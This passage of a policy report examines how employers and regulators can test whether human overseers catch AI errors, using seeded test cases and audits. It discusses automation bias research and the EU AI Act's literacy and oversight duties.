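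A database fault turned some of the tool's information into zeros, so for a time it showed some wrong scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the scores call screeners saw in their real work with the scores the tool should have shown. Screeners were less likely to follow the tool's recommendation when the score was wrong, even when departing from it required a supervisor's approval. They weren't simply ignoring the tool, because it had influenced their decisions.

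This is some of the best evidence that employed overseers can correct an AI system at work, but it doesn't show that they noticed the fault. Call screeners also had the caller's account and the family's records. Anyone who gave weight to those would agree with wrong scores less often than with correct ones, because correct scores fit the facts better. That would protect families just as well, but it would suggest that the screeners were helped by independent information and the habit of using it, rather than by skill at detecting AI errors. Most of the wrong scores were also close to the correct ones, so few of them were a hard test.

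A supervisor who had to approve each exception might have deterred call screeners from asking for one, as Green fears, or might have been a useful second reader. The approval requirement didn't stop call screeners from departing from wrong scores, but the results don't show whether they would have done so more often without it.

De-Arteaga and colleagues also suggest why these workers behaved differently from pilots. Most research on automation bias concerns diagnosis, where there is a fact to check. Research on predictions about people's behaviour has more often found the opposite problem, algorithm aversion, in which people ignore a tool after seeing it err. A loan officer predicts whether someone will repay, so by this reasoning a bank might have to worry about staff rejecting good advice as well as accepting bad advice.

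People may also catch errors in only one direction. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite a study of Maryland judges who received sentencing recommendations containing human mistakes. The judges tended to discount those that were mistakenly too high, but were more likely to go along with those that were mistakenly too low for violent offences.

### Why approval rates say little

A newer experiment, *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), is less encouraging than the hotline. Participants made decisions with advice from an AI system that was right in 75% of trials. They overrode the advice in 30.5% of all trials, but they overrode wrong advice in only 9.7% of all trials. Since the system was wrong in 25% of trials, they let about 61% of its errors stand. They also overrode about 28% of its correct advice. Richer displays of the advice changed how often people followed it but didn't make them better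 at telling good advice from bad.

These participants hardly rubber-stamped the advice, yet their miss rate was high. Employers should therefore be careful with approval rates, whether for staff reviewing AI outputs or for programmers reviewing the actions that software agents ask to take. Suppose that an overseer reviews 200 cases a day and one of them is wrong. An overseer who catches every error approves 99.5% of cases, and one who reads nothing approves 100%. An employer can't tell from an approval rate of 99.7% alone whether its staff are excellent or useless, because the cases they rejected may have been correct.

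### Measuring the miss rate

The employer could have a second person recheck four of the overseer's cases a day, chosen at random from about 200 (2%). If one case a day is wrong, the sample would include a wrong case about once every 50 working days. The employer could instead add two seeded cases a day.

| | Random audit of 2% | Two seeded cases a day |
|---|---|---|
| Cases examined in 20 working days | 80 | 40 |
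| Wrong cases among them, on average | 0.4 | 40 |
| Working days needed to collect 40 wrong cases | 2,000 (about nine years) | 20 |
| Chance of revealing an unexpected kind of error | Some | None |

If the overseer misses 12 of the 40 seeded cases, the estimated miss rate is 30%. The standard error is the square root of 0.3 × 0.7 ÷ 40, or about 7 percentage points, which gives a 95% range of roughly 16% to 44%. That range is wide, but it shows that the overseer is missing a substantial share of these errors, which the random audit would probably not have revealed.

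The estimate is too rough to rank staff after a month. If ten overseers all had a true miss rate of 30%, chance alone would typically produce measured rates ranging from 19% for the best to 41% for the worst. An employer that dismissed the worst and gave the best a bonus would mostly be acting on luck. Over 120 working days, each overseer would see 240 seeded cases, and the range would narrow to about 24–36%.

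Pooling results across overseers gives useful answers sooner. An employer with 20 overseers could seed everyone's cases but give only half the overseers a course, which would supply the missing comparison between audit alone and audit with training. After 20 days, each half would have seen 400 seeded cases. If overseers without the course missed 30% of these, the course would need to lower that rate by about nine points for the test to have a four-in-five chance of finding a statistically significant difference. The test would need more overseers if they varied a lot in ability. A bank could still run it in a month, adding 1% to each person's workload.

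Seeding also changes the miss rate it is meant to measure. If one case in 200 is wrong, adding two seeded errors triples the share of faulty cases from 0.5% to about 1.5%. In the signal-detection model described earlier, an ordinary reviewer who tries to make as few mistakes as possible would miss about 60% of errors at the lower rate and 46% at the higher one. Real people may not adjust as the model predicts, and the experiments with letters suggest planted targets guide attention rather than lower the threshold for raising an alarm. Either way, the employer can't assume the measured miss rate will hold if it stops seeding.

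Random audits are still useful because they can find kinds of error that nobody has thought to seed. With ten overseers, a 2% audit would catch a real error about once a week, if the auditor recognises it. The employer could then create new seeded cases from each error found.

### Gaming, consent and privacy

*Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (Hunter, Moulange and colleagues, 2024) proposes that organisations make reliance drills, which test whether a person can recognise mistakes in AI-generated advice, a standard part of risk management. Its main example is healthcare, where the most obvious danger is that a doctor misses a planted mistake and it reaches a patient. Drills are safe only if the software stops the case before anyone acts on it, and a hospital may have to use past cases instead.

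Overseers can also learn to pass the test without doing the job. Staff may recognise seeded cases by an odd date or a reused name, as some screeners recognise projected guns, and pay attention only to those. They may also flag far too many cases. A loan officer who rejects half of all recommendations at random will catch about half of the seeded errors without reading anything, so the employer has to count false alarms as well as misses.

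Secret tests can feel like traps, especially if they affect pay. The employer can tell staff that it uses seeded cases without saying which, and can agree with their representatives beforehand how it will use the results. In workshops run by Faas and colleagues, people checking an AI system's marking wanted to understand its strengths and weaknesses and to exchange views with other overseers. A weekly discussion of missed cases would let overseers do both, and they might resent the tests less if the results weren't used only for appraisal.

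Continuous video of someone's face is much harder to justify than a seeded case, which records only a work decision. In the carriers' trial, most of the truck drivers' comments concerned privacy and the size of the recorder. Drivers could cover the camera while resting in the sleeping compartment, but it could still record sound. Under EU data-protection law, employees' consent to monitoring is rarely valid, because they can rarely refuse their employer freely. Employers therefore usually need another legal basis, and they have to keep the monitoring proportionate to its purpose.

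The AI Act also bans AI systems that infer people's emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons (Article 5(1)(f)). Its recitals don't count physical states such as fatigue as emotions, and give detecting tiredness in professional pilots and drivers as an example. A company may therefore use a camera to detect that a safety driver is falling asleep, subject to other laws. Software that looks for boredom in a loan officer's face may be banned, because boredom is plausibly an emotion and the European Commission's guidelines limit the safety exception to protecting life and health, which a bad credit decision doesn't normally threaten.

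An employer that lawfully used an AI system to check its overseers would probably have to assign competent and trained people to oversee that system too, because the Act classes AI systems that monitor and evaluate workers' performance and behaviour as high-risk.

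## What deployers do and what regulators can check

An employer with 20 overseers could estimate their miss rate within a month by planting two known errors a day in each person's work. But few employers seem to test their staff on AI. In a spring 2026 survey of the German workforce, reported by Ad Hoc News, only 9% of employees had been formally assessed on their AI skills, and 13% had received any training before their employer introduced the tools. The argument from the workplace depends on organisations using their powers over staff, which many apparently don't do.

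### What employers report

Surveys of AI training in Germany give quite different figures. Bitkom, the digital industry association, found that 43% of companies offer no AI training, according to *EU AI Act Enforcement* (2026). The TÜV Association, which represents inspection and certification bodies, found that 27% of companies, and almost half of large ones, had trained staff to use AI, according to Kloepfel Consulting. MyBusinessFuture reports that seven in ten employees had no AI-specific training in the past year. These results are compatible, because a company can offer a course that few people have taken.

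None of these figures shows how long the training lasted or what it covered. In *An operational framework for AI literacy in the workplace*, a policy brief for the think tank interface, Velasco, Pal and Schneider (2026) find that employers' courses concentrate on productivity, whereas the AI Act is concerned with whether staff understand how systems fail. They add that no published evidence shows any AI literacy programme achieving what Article 4 requires. The trials with French pupils and US intelligence analysts suggest that short training can improve checking or perception, but neither tested a deployer's staff on a system they oversee.

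Employers nevertheless rate their staff highly. In KPMG's *AI is transforming the German economy faster than expected* (2026), 84% of companies said their employees were well or very well prepared to use AI. In the survey that Ad Hoc News reports, 73% of executives thought their teams were adequately prepared, but only 21% of staff felt secure using AI. This may be PwC's Global AI Jobs Barometer, to which *Germany's AI Readiness Gap* (2026) attributes a 21% figure. With so few employees assessed, most of these executives can't have had test results for most of their staff.

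The employees' answers may measure skill no better than the French pupils' answers did. An employee who feels insecure may check more carefully than a confident colleague.

All these surveys concern AI use in general, so overseers of high-risk systems may be better trained than the averages suggest. Velasco and colleagues cite Eurostat figures showing that 55% of large EU enterprises used AI in 2025, compared with 20% of all enterprises with ten or more employees, and large companies also train more. Besides providing training, employers decide how to manage AI use and measure its success. KPMG's *Generative AI in the German Economy 2026* (2026) reports that only 33% of companies manage the trustworthy use of AI strategically and company-wide, while 65% measure AI's success by gains in productivity and efficiency. A manager judged on those gains has a reason to welcome quick approvals.

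Some employers may not know which of their staff are overseeing AI. Companies used to decide which technologies their staff used, because installing them took a large investment. Employees can now usually start using generative AI on their own, as ZEW's *Hardly Any Companies Forbid the Use of AI* points out. A recruiter who pastes applications into a chatbot and asks for a ranking has become an overseer whom nobody has selected or trained and whose work nobody audits.

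### What the Commission asks for

The European Commission asks little of employers in *AI Literacy*, its questions and answers on Article 4. An organisation should give its staff a general understanding of AI, consider whether it is a provider or a deployer, identify the risks of its systems, and fit its measures to what staff already know and where they use AI. The Commission warns that asking staff to read a system's instructions may not be enough. But it says that Article 4 does not require organisations to measure employees' knowledge, and that they need no certificate and can simply keep an internal record of training or other guidance. According to Clemens (2026), in *EU AI Act Article 4*, the Commission kept the line about records when it updated the page on 27 July 2026, the day the weaker Article 4 took effect. Clemens, who runs a platform for freelancers, tells them that half a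 page of training notes a year is plenty.

The European Commission expects more for high-risk systems. It interprets Article 26 as requiring staff to be trained well enough to handle the system and ensure human oversight, but gives no way to check whether they are. In the same document, it promised guidelines on Articles 8 to 15 and Article 25, which would touch on literacy when discussing human oversight. Those articles include the provider's duty in Article 14 but not the deployer's duty in Article 26.

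The European Commission also publishes a collection of more than 40 examples of what organisations do, described in its *Revamped repository of AI literacy practices*. They include courses, workshops, awareness events and peer learning. Organisations submitted them through two surveys, according to data.europa.eu. The Commission checks submissions for transparency and reliability, but publication doesn't mean it has evaluated the practices, and copying one doesn't guarantee compliance. A bank can therefore learn how other companies teach their staff, but not which kind of teaching leads staff to catch more errors.

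Dutch guidance goes slightly further. In October 2025, according to SAIG's timeline, the Dutch Data Protection Authority published a four-step plan for AI literacy that ends with evaluation. Evaluation could mean a test on faulty outputs or a survey asking participants whether they liked the course.

### Forced errors and the draft standard

Spain's AI supervisory authority, AESIA, comes closest to asking employers to measure how well their staff catch errors. Its *Human oversight guideline* (2025), which isn't legally binding, recommends that providers build a "forced error" mode into high-risk systems. This mode makes the system produce some wrong outputs, and the deployer analyses how its staff respond. For example, a system that controls an insulin pump might propose an unsuitable dose based on abnormal blood values. The doctor should notice, mark the proposal as wrong and enter the correct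 dose.

This arrangement would help deployers that bought their system from a supplier and don't know its typical errors. They would use the mode before the system goes live and as a training exercise. AESIA also recommends evaluating whether staff have absorbed their training, especially when the system changes.

AESIA's guideline would allow planted errors only in test environments, because they might cause real harm during live use. This rule is sensible for insulin doses but seems too strict for loan applications, since a bank can intercept a planted error before anyone acts on it. Staff in a test environment will probably expect errors, as drivers do on a test track. The guideline also sets no acceptable rate of missed errors.

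A European standard on human oversight could eventually have more influence. ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) explains that companies may use harmonised standards, which are technical specifications, to show that they comply with the Act. DIN, the German standards body, published a draft of the oversight standard, *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), on 7 August 2026 and took comments until 7 October. Its table of contents includes clauses on testing for automation bias, reviewing who is assigned to oversight, and overload. It also separates retrospective review from continuous monitoring, a distinction that Articles 14 and 26 don't make.

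The draft has less than a page on automation bias, covering both awareness and testing. According to BSI's *AI trustworthiness framework*, the British listing of the same draft, the standard is mainly for organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service. So a testing clause may lead a provider to test its interface on a group of users before selling it. That would be useful, but a bank still wouldn't know whether its own loan officers catch errors at the end of a busy month. A parallel international draft standard, ISO/IEC's *Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025), covers the same subject.

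### Who is responsible for automation bias

The standard focuses on providers, following the structure of the Act. Laux and Ruschemeier criticise that structure in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*. Article 14 requires the provider to enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias, but the bias occurs in the deployer's organisation. Its likely causes include tiredness, workload, training, the social environment and whether people have to answer for their decisions. The provider controls the interface and the instructions, but the deployer controls most of the other factors. Yet Article 26, which sets out deployers' obligations, doesn't mention automation bias.

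Laux and Ruschemeier would narrow this gap by interpretation. They argue that the "necessary" competence, training and support in Article 26(2) should be read together with Article 14, so that deployers must also make overseers aware of the bias, as far as the deployers control its causes. They also argue that a provider must do more than issue a warning. Article 14 requires oversight to be effective, and a provider can't know whether oversight is effective if it never checks whether its warning made anyone more aware. Both readings are plausible, but no court has to adopt them.

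Deployers may also lack information they need from providers. In *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) worked with the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo on recruitment systems built on another company's general-purpose model. They found that the provider of such a system may struggle to get technical information about the underlying model, which makes it harder for the deployer to oversee the system. An employer in that position may not know which errors to train its recruiters to spot, however carefully it selects and supervises them.

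Enforcement is harder still because awareness is a state of mind. Laux and Ruschemeier note that one bad decision rarely proves automation bias, since people make mistakes for many reasons. Proof usually requires many decisions and an experiment, and they expect re-enacting an oversight process to cost too much. They consider expert testimony the most practical evidence for now. An expert could examine what the overseers had been told about the bias and check the times of their decisions for signs of inattention.

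People sometimes disagree about what the right decision was. Laux and Ruschemeier give the example of a hiring system whose provider considers selection fair if every group's selection rate is at least 80% of the highest group's rate. If the system selects four of ten men and three of ten women, the women's rate is 75% of the men's, which fails the test. But selecting one more woman would have made the rates equal, so an overseer may reasonably attribute the difference to chance and let the result stand. EU discrimination law has also relied more on context and judicial intuition than on such statistics. Whether the overseer missed an error therefore depends on whose definition of fairness applies.

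Seeded test cases avoid some of these difficulties because they yield many decisions and nobody has to reconstruct anything afterwards. But a high miss rate doesn't by itself prove automation bias, because the overseers might not know enough to recognise the errors. To check, the employer could give the same cases to other overseers without the AI's recommendation. If that group gets far more of them right, the recommendation is probably misleading people. Seeding won't help where the right answer is in dispute.

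Awareness campaigns can also make overseers too distrustful. Providers that want to look compliant might encourage overseers to distrust every output, which would harm deployers and applicants when overseers reject good recommendations. Laux and Ruschemeier accept that the law may deliberately tolerate some of these mistakes to keep humans in charge of decisions. They propose that harmonised standards refer to the current state of research on how people work with AI, so that requirements change with the evidence.

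### What an inspector can see

*Doctrine as a Fixed Point* argues that regulators are no better able than clients to verify that an overseer can override a system. Records of appointments and courses don't show whether anyone is alert. But some kinds of evidence an inspector could ask for are more informative than others.

| Evidence | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Appointment and job description | Who is responsible | Whether that person has time to check |
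| Course records | Who attended | Whether they learned or applied anything |
| Times of decisions | Approvals too fast for anyone to have read the file | Whether slower reviewers were paying attention |
| Log of overrides | That staff do overrule the system | Whether they overruled it in the right cases |
| Results on seeded test cases | The share of known errors caught | How staff handle errors nobody thought to plant |

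Langer and colleagues expect compliance testing to fall between checklists and experiments. A checklist might cover whether the overseer knows about overtrust, has had adequate training and has a stop button. It is cheap, but a company can pass it without effective oversight. Uber could have ticked at least two of these boxes for its operator in Tempe, who had completed a three-week course and could brake at any moment. Experiments would show whether overseers detect errors and intervene correctly, but they require expertise in psychology, their results may not transfer to other settings, and companies might have to repeat them whenever the system or the staff changed.

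One solution Langer and colleagues suggest is to start with a checklist and add an experiment if the results aren't clear. But a company with complete course records might get a clear result on the checklist and never face a test, however many errors its staff missed. Testing some companies at random would avoid this. For case review, testing may also take less work than Langer and colleagues fear, since seeding can add as little as 1% to the workload. Testing a dashboard operator would probably require a simulator.

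So regulators can check overseers' performance as well as procedure. EU aviation rules already require airport screeners to stop work if they catch too few of the fake threats projected into their X-ray images. A regulator could get similar evidence about loan officers by requiring banks to report the officers' results on seeded cases, and could supply some of the cases itself so that banks didn't make them too easy.

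Without such a requirement, an employer has a legal reason not to test its staff. The Commission says in its questions and answers that penalties under Article 4 are more likely after an incident that resulted from a lack of appropriate training. A course record helps an employer defend itself. A test showing that staff missed 30% of planted errors could weaken its case, particularly if it had then done nothing. A regulator could reduce this disincentive by treating a poor result as a reason to improve oversight and penalizing only employers that ignored it or never tested.

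*Doctrine as a Fixed Point* considers another approach, in which a company that sells human backup for AI work promises to pay if the backup fails. Promising a large payment would be costly for a company whose staff couldn't step in. But the customer has to show that the backup failed, and the people most affected are often not customers. For example, an applicant whom a bank wrongly refused has no contract with the company that sold the backup.

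### The dispute over the weaker literacy duty

The 2026 amendment to Article 4 removed any mention of a sufficient level of literacy. Supporters think the old wording was too demanding and too vague for small firms. The amendment's recital, as quoted by Clemens, refers to "an additional compliance burden, particularly for smaller enterprises". Clemens adds that nobody had defined "sufficient", and that a training industry grew up around the missing definition. AI Campus' *EU AI Act* (2026) calls the result pragmatic because employers still have to act, while the Commission and member states must help them with practical examples. AI Campus offers free AI courses, so it benefits from the duty remaining in place. Digital Watch's *AI Act strengthens training rules despite 2025 Digital Omnibus reforms* describes a November 2025 proposal that would have replaced the mandatory duty.

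The case for flexibility is strong when staff use AI in very different ways. A translator who needs to know that chatbots invent facts doesn't need a credit reviewer's training, and a six-person firm can't run a training department. No employer can guarantee what each employee will understand. But employers can choose only how they support literacy, not whether they do. Even if a firm decided that a second reviewer would catch more errors than a course, it would still need to do something about literacy.

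The Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a German political foundation, makes a more fundamental case against mandatory training. It argues that AI products are still too varied for courses to teach reliable routines, and that technical and organisational measures matter more. It compares this to a car park, where a barrier at the exit works better than urging drivers to buy a ticket. Some of the evidence supports this view. For example, trainee teachers resisted misleading advice better when they had to record their own judgement first. But a barrier works because the machine can check who has paid. If software could identify which AI outputs were wrong, it could also correct them without an overseer.

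Velasco and colleagues object that the amendment reduces employers' legal exposure without making the duty any clearer. They argue that AI courses have no minimum quality standard, and that sellers have every incentive to offer training that looks compliant without testing whether anyone has learned anything. They also cite a review that found the validated tests of AI literacy were designed for students and the general public. They oppose certificates for now because a certificate based on poor tests would only make superficial compliance look rigorous.

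This criticism applies to the old duty almost as much as to the new one. Even when Article 4 required a sufficient level of literacy, the Commission didn't require employers to measure it. The amendment weakened a legal argument that could have been made after an incident, but it didn't end a practice of testing. How authorities will interpret Article 26(2) matters more for overseers. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) notes that this article still imposes more specific requirements on deployers of high-risk systems.

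Velasco and colleagues propose that anyone who oversees a high-risk system have a documented competence assessment, reviewed at least once a year and whenever the system changes. This would be clearly better than a course record. But an annual assessment has the same limitation as the new certificates for safety drivers, so an authority adopting the proposal would learn more by also asking for results from ordinary working days.
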